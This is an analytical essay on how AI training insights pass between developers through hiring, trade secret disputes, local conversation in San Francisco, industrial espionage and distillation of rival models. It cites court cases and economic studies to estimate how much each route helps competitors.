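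Agents may improve quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that a test run only once shows how good models were at the time, but little about later models. On MLE-bench, which sets agents machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. Agents in those competitions can use any method that scores well, so the rise doesn't prove that they have improved as much at following someone else's method.

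*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), the newest broad test of how well agents reproduce research, covers 93 tasks from many scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 59 per cent on average, but it passed 90 per cent, the mark for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. This average isn't comparable with the one from PaperBench, which is a different test. A company might be satisfied with agents that do 59 per cent of the work, since its engineers can do the rest.

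If rivals could reconstruct methods faster, a developer's decisions about publishing would matter more. Suppose a company holds back a paper for six months, and its rivals then need three months to get the method working. Copying accounts for a third of the nine-month lag. If agents make copying ten times as fast, it takes about nine days, and almost all of the remaining lag comes from the embargo. A company that never publishes would keep the method to itself for longer, but with copying this fast, rivals would need only a rough description, which an engineer who leaves to join them could give in an afternoon.

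## What do researchers carry with them when they change employer?

An engineer who joins a rival takes with her much of the know-how that her old employer's papers leave out. She may use her own skill for any employer, but not the knowledge that belongs to her old one. The law doesn't draw a sharp line between the two. How long an employer can keep her away from competitors depends on where she works.

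### Secrets and skills

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, gives unpublished source code, proprietary training data and new architecture choices as examples from AI. A method that most people in the field already know doesn't qualify, even if a company marks it confidential.

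The main federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, prohibits companies and people from acquiring a trade secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. It also prohibits them from disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) lists these three prohibitions, and merely possessing a secret is not among them.

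Employees may take their general skill and experience with them. Apple won a Californian case on this point in 2020, after Hooked Media sued over staff Apple had hired. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the court reasoned that letting companies sue former employees for using their own knowledge would in effect impose a ban on competition that the employees had never agreed to.

The distinction is hard to apply to what people remember. Suppose an engineer knows from her last job that a certain method fails on large models. When a new colleague proposes it, she advises against it without saying why. Her old employer might consider that the use of a secret rather than experience, as she might see it, but will probably never hear about the conversation.

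### Where employers can make people wait

A non-compete clause avoids this problem by barring an employee from working for competitors for a fixed period, whatever she remembers. California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses, and it strengthened its ban in January 2024. According to Mondaq, employees can now sue over these clauses, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers had to tell staff that their existing clauses were void.

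Californian courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" argument, which works in many other states. A company making this argument claims that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she is bound to use the company's secrets there. Beck Reed Riden traces the rejection to a 2002 ruling, in which a court said the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes.

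In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and is no wider or longer than reasonably necessary. China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The restrictions can last up to two years, during which the employer must pay the former employee compensation.

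Even a short wait before joining a competitor can matter. DeepSeek and Moonshot released their reasoning models about four months after OpenAI launched o1. An OpenAI researcher who had left on launch day under an enforceable six-month non-compete clause could not have joined either company until after it had released its model.

Without non-competes, trade secret law is one of the few protections a Californian company has left, according to Mondaq. Companies across all industries filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect in 2016.

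### What xAI failed to show

The best-known of these disputes in AI began in September 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI that summer. According to xAI, the engineer Xuechen Li copied its entire source code to a personal cloud account while OpenAI was recruiting him. Another engineer allegedly sent source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started there.

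Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that the company "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had acquired or used the secrets itself, or encouraged people to steal them. It alleged only that an OpenAI recruiter had talked to Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had replied "nw!" to an unknown message from him at about the time of one of the downloads. Lin had already indicated in her notice before the hearing that this was not enough.

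An employer can also be liable for its staff's actions, but only if they use the stolen secrets in their new jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Li never worked at OpenAI, which withdrew its offer after xAI obtained a court order barring him from starting there until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. Beck Reed Riden points out that winning this order damaged xAI's later case, because OpenAI could hardly have benefited from the work of someone it never employed.

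The second engineer did join OpenAI, but xAI had no evidence that he used the code there. In the notice, Lin wrote that if copying alone were enough, a company would risk liability whenever a new hire had secretly taken something from a previous employer. That would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession".

In the final version of its lawsuit, xAI had narrowed its argument to a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI engineers as a job candidate. xAI claimed that he had revealed the reinforcement learning and other post-training methods behind its Grok 4 model. It also claimed that OpenAI knew it was behind in this area and wanted to know more, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

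On 15 June 2026, Lin dismissed the case again and told xAI that another attempt would be "futile", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Mondaq explains her two main reasons. First, xAI had inferred that Li showed or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to the recruitment process. Second, even if Li did reveal secrets, OpenAI had only listened, and acquiring a secret requires some active effort. Lin also held that asking recruits about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

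The dispute may not be over. In July, Blumberg reported in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that xAI had given notice of an appeal and that OpenAI wanted xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs. Konnath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* that a judge refused that request on 30 September because xAI's failed claims were not "objectively specious".

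No court established what Li told OpenAI, and OpenAI says it obtained no xAI secrets. But the case shows how an insight could pass between companies without anyone changing jobs. Candidates routinely describe their recent work to expert interviewers, and some methods take only a few sentences to explain. A company that knowingly used a secret learned this way could still be liable. If its engineers had no reason to recognise it as a secret, the candidate's old employer would probably have a claim only against the candidate.

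### Why use is hard to prove

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to show that its methods had ended up in OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden describes how WeRide, a maker of self-driving cars, made a similar case in 2019. Its former chief executive had started a competitor, AllRide, which demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after another WeRide employee's last day. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction.

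Fast development is weaker evidence in AI that a company took a rival's secrets, because rivals so often reach the same point at nearly the same time. If Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within two weeks of o1's announcement, as rumour has it, it was five times as fast as AllRide, but a company already working on reinforcement learning could have done that without taking anything. Outsiders also can't see most of what went into a model, and even its developers can't fully explain how it produces a given answer.

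Apple has had more success against OpenAI in a case about hardware. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, it alleges that a former engineer kept a company laptop, used a login flaw to download confidential files while working for OpenAI, and joked about it to a colleague. OpenAI's hardware chief, also a former Apple employee, allegedly told candidates to bring real components to their interviews. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says Apple is trying to stop its employees from leaving.

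At a hearing on 14 October 2026, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. Hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI, but Apple's lawyer said only a few of them were "bad apples". Hours before the hearing, OpenAI said that an employee who had left Apple for OpenAI and later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts.

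Most of Apple's evidence consists of downloads, messages and physical parts. An engineer who remembers a training method leaves no such evidence, so trade secret law protects a large code base much better than an insight short enough to memorise. Yet RAND's researchers found that some of the most valuable insights are short. A non-compete would protect both code and insights, but developers in California can't use one.

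### One recruit or a whole team

A recruit usually knows only part of her old employer's training system. She may know how her team filtered its training text, but not how another team kept thousands of chips working together. Samuel Slater, by contrast, could rebuild English spinning machines in Rhode Island because one apprentice could learn how all of them worked. A recruit's new employer will also have different code and perhaps different chips, so she may have to find the right settings again.

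Colleagues who leave together can bring knowledge of several parts of a system and how they fit together. The clearest case is Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, including people who had built GPT-3. One commenter on Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3's imitators guessed that Anthropic had matched the model internally around the middle of 2021, about six months after its founding. That would be nearly a year before Meta published OPT-175B. Cottier later accepted that OPT was probably much weaker than GPT-3 overall, so Anthropic's model may also have been the better copy.

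The date is only a guess, and even if it is right, the comparison with Meta doesn't show how much private knowledge helped Anthropic's founders. OpenAI had already published GPT-3's design, and most of Meta's delay came before it started its project. Anthropic's founders had seen the results from inside OpenAI and didn't need to be persuaded that large models were worth building, so their experience may have saved them time mainly in deciding what to do.

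How quickly a team rebuilds its own work is also weak evidence of how quickly strangers could learn it. When Anthropic matched GPT-3, another company had the know-how, but few additional people may have gained it. To spread it further, the founders had to train new colleagues, who could later take it elsewhere.

### Can hiring widen a lead?

Hiring spreads insights, but it doesn't always help the companies that are behind. In 2025, Meta used exceptionally large pay offers to recruit researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals. A rich company can catch up this way, but if the richest company is already in front, it can use the same kind of offers to learn what its rivals know.

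Suppose a leader has 50 private insights, its only rival has 10 different ones, and each researcher knows a tenth of their employer's. Someone who leaves the leader for the rival brings five new insights, while someone who moves the other way brings one. The gap narrows unless the leader hires at least five people from the rival for each one it loses.

The leader is better off with several rivals. If five companies each have 10 insights that nobody else knows, the leader can hire one person from each and gain five. That makes up for losing one employee to one of these rivals, and puts the leader further ahead of the other four. This can't continue for long, because the second recruit from a team will mostly know the same things as the first.

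These sums leave out what researchers discover after they move. A company that loses one of its best people still knows her old methods, but her next idea will belong to her new employer. The highest-paying developer may gain more from its recruits' new ideas than from anything they remember. Hiring records can't separate these two benefits, because they only show who moved where.

Some researchers leave American companies for Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, formerly a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in 2025. These researchers are free to take their general skill with them, and American export controls on chips don't prevent that. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiments to skip might help a Chinese company more than an American one, because the Chinese company has fewer chips to waste on failures. But it would still need enough chips to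 use what the researcher knows.

A recruit's knowledge of her old employer's methods goes out of date as the employer finds better ones. Good judgement stays useful for longer than knowledge of exact settings, so an experienced researcher remains valuable even when most of the secrets she remembers are obsolete.

If automated research made progress ten times as fast, researchers' knowledge would go out of date ten times as fast. A British or Chinese developer could then protect a large lead with a fairly short non-compete, but a Californian developer, which can't enforce one, would have to persuade its researchers to stay.

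## Does the concentration of developers in San Francisco spread their ideas?

Engineers can share useful ideas with people at rival companies without changing jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs within about 40 miles. The argument that this proximity spreads ideas is that staff of rival companies live near each other and go to the same parties, so they can share insights short enough to explain in casual conversation.

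Most of the evidence that the concentration of developers in San Francisco spreads their ideas comes from insiders' impressions. Aschenbrenner wrote that people with access to important secrets talked at San Francisco parties, and participants in RAND's workshops thought a chat could give away an idea like the attention mechanism. Neither source measures how much rivals learned this way.

Similar stories long predate today's AI companies. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) quotes the writer Tom Wolfe, who in 1983 described the bars where Silicon Valley's semiconductor engineers went after work to gossip and brag. It also cites AnnaLee Saxenian, who argued that such contact was a large part of why the Valley overtook the technology district around Boston. Another study it cites compared American counties that introduced prohibition at different times and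 found that invention declined and changed direction when the bars closed.

A leak doesn't require most people to be careless. If n people know an insight, and each has the same chance p of revealing it to a rival's employee in any month, then

chance of a leak within t months = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

Suppose p is one in a thousand. If 1,000 people know the insight, as Dean assumes for a leading developer, a leak within six months is almost certain. If only 30 people know it, the chance is about 16 per cent. People aren't equally talkative, and nobody knows the true value of p, but the number of people who know an insight clearly matters a great deal.

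### Phone records and patents

Conversations leave no records, so Atkin and colleagues looked for places where workers could have talked. They used location data that apps had collected from about 50 million American smartphones between September 2016 and November 2017. If a phone appeared in a building used by a patenting company during at least 20 different hours in a month, they assumed its owner worked there. This gave them more than 51,000 workers at companies within 50 miles of Stanford University, an area that includes San Francisco.

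They counted a meeting whenever workers from two different buildings each spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square, about 150 metres across. Some phones report their location more often than others, so the researchers calculated a rate:

meeting rate = recorded meetings ÷ meetings that could have happened while both workers' phones were reporting

They then checked whether companies whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often. American law requires patent applicants to list the relevant earlier work they know about, so a citation is some evidence that knowledge has passed between companies.

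The difficulty is that people arrange to meet those they want to learn from, and companies doing similar work often choose offices near each other. Either habit would link meetings to citations even if nobody learned anything in conversation. Atkin and colleagues dealt with this in several steps:

1. They compared pairs of companies that were equally far apart, by distance and by driving time, and whose workers lived in similar kinds of neighbourhood.
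2. They predicted how often two companies' workers would meet from how often their neighbours' workers met. They used only neighbours in industries that had never cited each other's patents and did little or no business together.
3. They ignored neighbours' meetings within five kilometres of either company, because a company might choose its office for the cafés nearby.

Suppose a medical equipment company is next door to Apple and a caterer is next door to Google. If the equipment company's workers and the caterer's workers often end up in the same restaurants, that is probably because of where they live, eat and drive, not because they want to share research. The same roads and restaurants should bring Apple's and Google's workers together by chance.

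By this method, cutting meetings by a quarter would reduce citations between companies by about 8 per cent. The estimate did not change when the researchers took account of workers who had moved from one company to the other, so job changes alone do not explain it. In a simpler comparison, taking meetings into account weakened the link between distance and citations by 62 per cent. The higher rate of citation between nearby companies is apparently due largely to their workers meeting more often.

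The final estimate, which removes the influence of arranged meetings, was more than twice as large as the raw link between meetings and citations. It should have been smaller if arranged meetings had inflated the raw link. Atkin and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in the phone data, which would have made the raw link look too weak. A separate check that corrected only for noise raised the estimate by 89 per cent, which supports their explanation.

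They got similar results whether they used the neighbours' meetings from working hours or from evenings and weekends. They took this as a sign that they were measuring the effect of chance encounters and not of business meetings. They think ideas probably spread when somebody waiting for coffee runs into a university friend or a former colleague, not when strangers in a queue start discussing their inventions. If so, each researcher who moves between AI companies also creates new opportunities for talk, because she still has friends at the company she left.

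### Patents are public and training methods aren't

The phone study is good evidence that meeting people spreads technical knowledge, but the knowledge it measures is public. An engineer who hears about a patent over coffee and later cites it has learned about a document that anyone could have read. AI developers keep many of their most valuable methods secret, and the study can't show how often people reveal secrets to their friends.

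Conversation could matter less for secrets than for patents, because people are more careful with information they could be fired for sharing. It could also matter more, because an engineer who misses a conversation about a secret training method can't look the method up in a database, as an inventor might with a patent. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

The companies in the study were also much less aware of each other than OpenAI and Anthropic are. Of about 218 million possible pairs of offices, fewer than 400,000 had any citations between them. Meetings mainly affected whether one office cited another at all. Among pairs that already had citations, the effect on the number of citations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If meetings mostly help people discover work they had never heard of, they may do less to spread ideas between AI developers, which already follow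 their competitors closely.

Atkin and colleagues also estimated that if the 20 most-cited organisations left Silicon Valley, other organisations would cite them about 8 per cent less on average. The estimated fall was under 1 per cent for Apple and over 30 per cent for Stanford University. If a quarter of office workers worked from home permanently, citations would fall by about 5 per cent. If secrets spread in the same way as knowledge of patents, an AI developer that left San Francisco to protect its secrets might therefore prevent only a small part of their spread.

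### Are inventors more productive in large clusters?

Inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster of others in their field went on to produce more patents, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021), which followed 109,846 American inventors. Moretti concluded that the cluster was the cause. The ten largest computer science clusters contained 69 per cent of the country's inventors in that field.

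His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, meaning an inventor's output rises by about 0.07 per cent when the cluster grows by 1 per cent. Doubling the cluster would therefore be associated with about 5 per cent more patents per inventor. But larger clusters could have more patents per inventor for other reasons. The most promising inventors may move to them, or a local subsidy may attract inventors and pay for their research.

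Moretti used two tests to rule out such explanations, but Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title as Moretti's paper, found serious errors in both. The first test, based on inventors' moves, did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. A corrected version found no effect. The second used changes in the number of inventors in other cities. Moretti's program had not sorted the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city in two years. After Wiebe fixed this, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

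The American Economic Review, which had published Moretti's paper, published the comment in July 2026. Wiebe doesn't claim to have proved that clusters have no effect. Errors in the records of who moved where could hide a real effect, for example. But the 5 per cent figure now describes a correlation whose cause is uncertain.

In a blog post about the comment, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe describes eight smaller problems. Moretti had reported that patents from large clusters were also better, judging by how often later patents cited them. Because some patents had no citations, he added a tiny number to each count before taking logarithms. With a more common adjustment, quality instead fell as clusters grew. Wiebe suggests that large clusters may contain companies that file many weak patents to use in lawsuits. However, he found that the correlation between cluster size and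 the number of patents was much stronger in large clusters than Moretti had reported.

Even if Moretti was right about the cause, inventors might be more productive because they can find better-suited jobs or because specialised suppliers are nearby, rather than because they learn from each other in conversation. A rise in their output also doesn't show that secrets have reached a rival. The phone study is more relevant to the San Francisco claim because it measures contact between particular companies.

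### Keeping up from London, Hangzhou and Beijing

Google DeepMind, which is based in London, surpassed GPT-3 within seven months, but this is weak evidence that developers can keep up without hearing the talk in San Francisco. DeepMind hardly needed gossip, because OpenAI had published GPT-3's design. DeepMind was also never isolated from California. Its parent company is there, and many of DeepMind's own researchers have been there too since it merged with Google's other main AI group in 2023.

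The Chinese developers are a better test, because their staff are very unlikely to have been meeting OpenAI's researchers socially. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou and Moonshot is in Beijing, more than 1,000 kilometres apart. They released their reasoning models on the same day, about four months after OpenAI launched o1.

Anthropic, in the same city as OpenAI, is rumoured to have needed only about two weeks. We would expect this if ideas spread through local talk, but the rumour is about an internal model, while the Chinese dates are for public releases. Anthropic's public release came about five weeks after DeepSeek's.

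Reasoning models are also a poor test of whether ideas spread faster locally, because on the day o1 launched, developers in both Hangzhou and San Francisco learned that the technique worked. Local talk should matter most for improvements that customers can't see. Suppose a developer in San Francisco finds a way to filter text that lets it train equally good models with a fifth less computation. An engineer at a nearby company might hear about it from a friend within months, while a company in Hangzhou might have to discover it independently.

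If many such improvements spread through conversation, San Francisco's developers should have models about as good as each other's and better than everyone else's. To some extent they do. Longpre estimates that models with published weights, many of the best of them Chinese, trailed the leading closed models by three to six months. But American export controls on chips would produce much the same pattern. DeepMind had plenty of chips and remained among the leading developers while most of its researchers were in London, which suggests that a shortage of chips explains more of the Chinese developers' gap than missed conversations do.

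The size of the gap also roughly indicates how much local talk could help. Even if San Francisco's developers owed a six-month lead entirely to talk, at the usual pace of progress it would help them only as much as having about 1.7 times the computing power. Some of the lead must also come from chips and data. The benefit of talk could be larger only if Chinese developers were making up for missing it in some other way, such as by finding more insights of their own.

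Chinese developers can learn ideas from San Francisco through papers, hiring and distillation. Several of them, including Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance, are also clustered in Beijing, where engineers may gossip as much as they do in San Francisco. Comparing the two countries therefore can't show what would happen to a developer whose staff never talked to rivals. Ideas also travel from China to the United States without personal contact, as they did when DeepSeek published its paper on R1.

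The Chinese developers' success shows that a company can stay within several months of the frontier without being located near the leading developers. Local talk may still hurt a leader, because a rival in San Francisco may learn in weeks what one in Beijing takes months to find. During a takeoff, that delay could matter a lot.

Better evidence would come from tracking one secret improvement and comparing how long it took nearby and distant rivals to start using it. Only the companies have those dates. Outsiders could instead watch what happens if leading developers publish less and make it harder to train on their models' outputs. If distant rivals then fell behind while nearby ones kept up, local talk would become a much more likely explanation for how ideas spread. Some distant rivals might still have access to that talk, because an intelligence service can send someone to the same parties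 on their behalf.

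## How much can espionage and covert copying deliver?

Listening at a San Francisco party is one of many ways a foreign agent could steal an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 in nine categories, which include recruiting or pressuring staff, stealing passwords, breaking into software, entering buildings and working through a supplier. They took 38 from RAND's earlier report on model weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation or glimpse it on a screen.

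### What the experts' ratings mean

In May 2025, RAND consulted 20 specialists in AI research and security, ten at a workshop and ten remotely. They judged whether each route was feasible for five classes of attacker. These ranged from roughly one amateur with a few days and $1,000 to an operation of about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion, which only the most capable governments could run.

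The specialists consistently ranked human sources as a greater threat than technical intrusion. They also thought that even the weakest attackers could use several of the routes, because these depend more on mistakes by the developer's staff than on the attacker's skill. But their human sources included employees who give something away by accident as well as those who spy, so the ranking applies to gossip as much as to espionage.

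The specialists gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A high score means that most of the specialists thought a route could work. If 18 of them say yes to one route and ten say yes to another, the first scores higher even if it would usually fail. The scores don't measure how often attackers use a route or how much they learn from it. RAND's researchers did not try to estimate the damage from any particular theft, and they warn that their list is incomplete.

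The answers also depended on the participants' backgrounds. Specialists from intelligence mostly considered advanced physical protection essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it was worth the cost. A different group of 20 might have given different scores. The exercise is still useful because successful thefts tend to stay hidden, so informed opinion is often the best evidence available.

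### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was committed by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he left the company in December 2023. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages of this material, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

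Only part of this material counts as algorithmic insight, because RAND's definition excludes chips. The software that coordinates the chips counts because it contains know-how that makes training more efficient. The Justice Department's description of the files does not mention recipes for training Google's language models.

While still at Google, Ding negotiated with a young Chinese company about becoming its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from that November referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

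In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, and Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

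No public evidence shows that a leading Chinese developer obtained the files. According to Courthouse News, Ding argued before the trial that he had never managed to disclose the secrets to anyone. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help customers train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but it is unclear how much of Google's work went into it.

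The American government sanctioned Zhisuan on 19 October 2026. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that it accused of funding Zhisuan, and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus denies that it invested. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets, wording that leaves open whether the company gained anything.

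In his August ruling, Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding kept copying files for almost a year at a company with far more security staff than most AI developers have. Court records mostly describe people who got caught, and a competent intelligence service would presumably do better.

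### The break-in at OpenAI

The other well-known case involved an outsider. In 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

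Nobody has shown that a rival gained from this break-in. But securing the models did not protect the forum where people discussed how to improve them. A forum also contains guesses, jokes and abandoned plans, so a thief would have had trouble telling which ideas OpenAI went on to use.

### How much did stolen knowledge help East Germany?

We can't tell what theft is worth from two AI cases in which nobody has been proven to benefit. East Germany provides better evidence because records of its spying survived. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They compared the amount each industrial sector received with changes in the productivity gap between that sector and its West German counterpart.

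They used total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

total factor productivity = output ÷ combined input of labour and capital

An industry that learns a better chemical process can produce more with the same workers and machines. Productivity is therefore a reasonable place to look for the effect of stolen know-how, since total output can also rise simply because an industry adds workers and machines. Productivity is loosely comparable to compute efficiency in AI.

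Stolen information significantly narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without industrial espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry was half as productive as West German industry in 1989, it would have been about 43 per cent as productive without espionage. That is a relative gain of about 0.7 per cent a year over twenty years.

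BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a Barcelona School of Economics summary of an earlier version of the study, says the average productivity gap would have been 9.5 per cent bigger without the spying. This percentage measures something different from the later one, so the two can't be compared directly, but both indicate that spying helped East Germany and that it remained well behind. The researchers got similar results when they used output per worker instead of total factor productivity.

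Two details matter more for AI than the overall estimate. First, most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, so the volume of stolen material is a poor guide to its value. Ding's 2,000 pages could be worth less to a rival than one paragraph about a training method. Second, the gains were larger in sectors where East Germany was already fairly close to the West German frontier. China's trouble with stealth fighters fits this pattern, and so does the fact that Germany's navy copied British battleships easily.

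A developer that already does good research has the most to gain from stealing, which is a problem for a country that hopes to replace research with theft. Engineers who spend their time adapting stolen designs have less time for their own. If the country's research declines as a result, it may fall further from the frontier and then get less out of each new secret.

Theft could still do more for an AI developer than it did for East Germany. East Germany's spies had to serve a whole economy, including industries that needed new factories before they could use a stolen process. An AI developer could aim all its spying at a few competitors and try out a stolen method on chips it already owned. But AI methods may go out of date sooner than chemical processes did.

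### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also copy a rival's model without obtaining any secret files, by training its own model on the answers the rival's model gives (distillation). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

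| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive replies to suit censorship rules |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and using tools as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, and using and coordinating tools |

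Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It had matched internet addresses and details of the requests to the companies, in some cases to individual researchers, and other AI companies had seen some of the same activity. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't verify the match. Anthropic also competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips, which gives it a reason to emphasise how much the developers depend on American models.

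Anthropic accepts that distillation is common and legitimate. It objects to who used Claude, how they got access and what they did with the answers. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, placed the accusations in a long-running argument about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* was less cautious and listed them as an example of China "stealing America's best work".

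DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training on answers from OpenAI's models. China's commerce ministry made a much broader denial in October 2026, responding to the sanctions in the Ding case. It said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, Associated Press reported. The ministry's denial is too general to answer the claim that particular researchers at DeepSeek had used Claude.

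### What the answers contain

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the three developers gained. If each of the 16 million answers was 1,000 words long, they would total 16 billion words, a tiny fraction of the text used in a large model's main training run. But post-training needs far less material. DeepSeek used only a few thousand worked examples at one stage of training R1, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could have had a noticeable effect on a later model. Measuring that effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused developers could do.

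Distillation copies a model's behaviour but reveals little about how the developer built the model. When Anthropic releases a better model, a rival that relies on distillation has to collect new answers or find its own way to improve. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had less need to switch so quickly if it had learned how Anthropic improves its models.

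The answers do reveal some of the method. They can show how a capable agent breaks a long task into steps, when it uses a tool and how it checks its work. A rival can then design its own training to reward the same habits. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer can use such grades as the scores in reinforcement learning, which saves it from building that part of the training system itself.

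DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed and write it out step by step. The result may be good training material, but it might not match the steps Claude actually took to reach the answer. It reveals even less about how Anthropic taught Claude to reason.

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of these Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on abilities they took from American models. It may be right about some of them, but its figures don't establish that. The Chinese model attracting the most attention in June 2026 was GLM-5.2. Axios reported that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one ranking and cost about a fifth as much to run. Its developer, Z.ai, was not one of the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Z.ai could have distilled an American model without being noticed, but it could also have caught up by other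 means.

A rival can distill only a model that it can query, so the copy has to come after the original's release. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders cannot distill it and would have to steal the weights or find out how the developer made the model.

### What a thief still needs

A stolen training method is useful only to someone with the machines to run it. Zhisuan's plan to reproduce a platform of ten thousand chips would have required something close to ten thousand chips, regardless of what Ding had on his computer. Distillation also takes computing power because, as Anthropic points out, a developer must still train the student model, and doing this at scale requires advanced chips.

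The thief also needs people who can fill in what the stolen material leaves out. Code written for Google's own chips won't run unchanged on other hardware, and the engineers who adapt it have to know which features are essential and which only suited Google's machines. A leading AI developer has such engineers, just as the Soviet Union had physicists who could check its stolen bomb design. But those AI engineers might eventually have found the same method themselves, in which case the theft only saves some months of work.

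Stolen methods lose value while the thief learns to use them. If the leader's methods become three times as efficient each year and a thief takes a year to get a stolen set working, the leader will by then need only a third as much computation for the same result. A single theft may therefore bring a rival close to where the leader used to be. To keep up with the leader, the rival needs a steady supply of new secrets or good research of its own.

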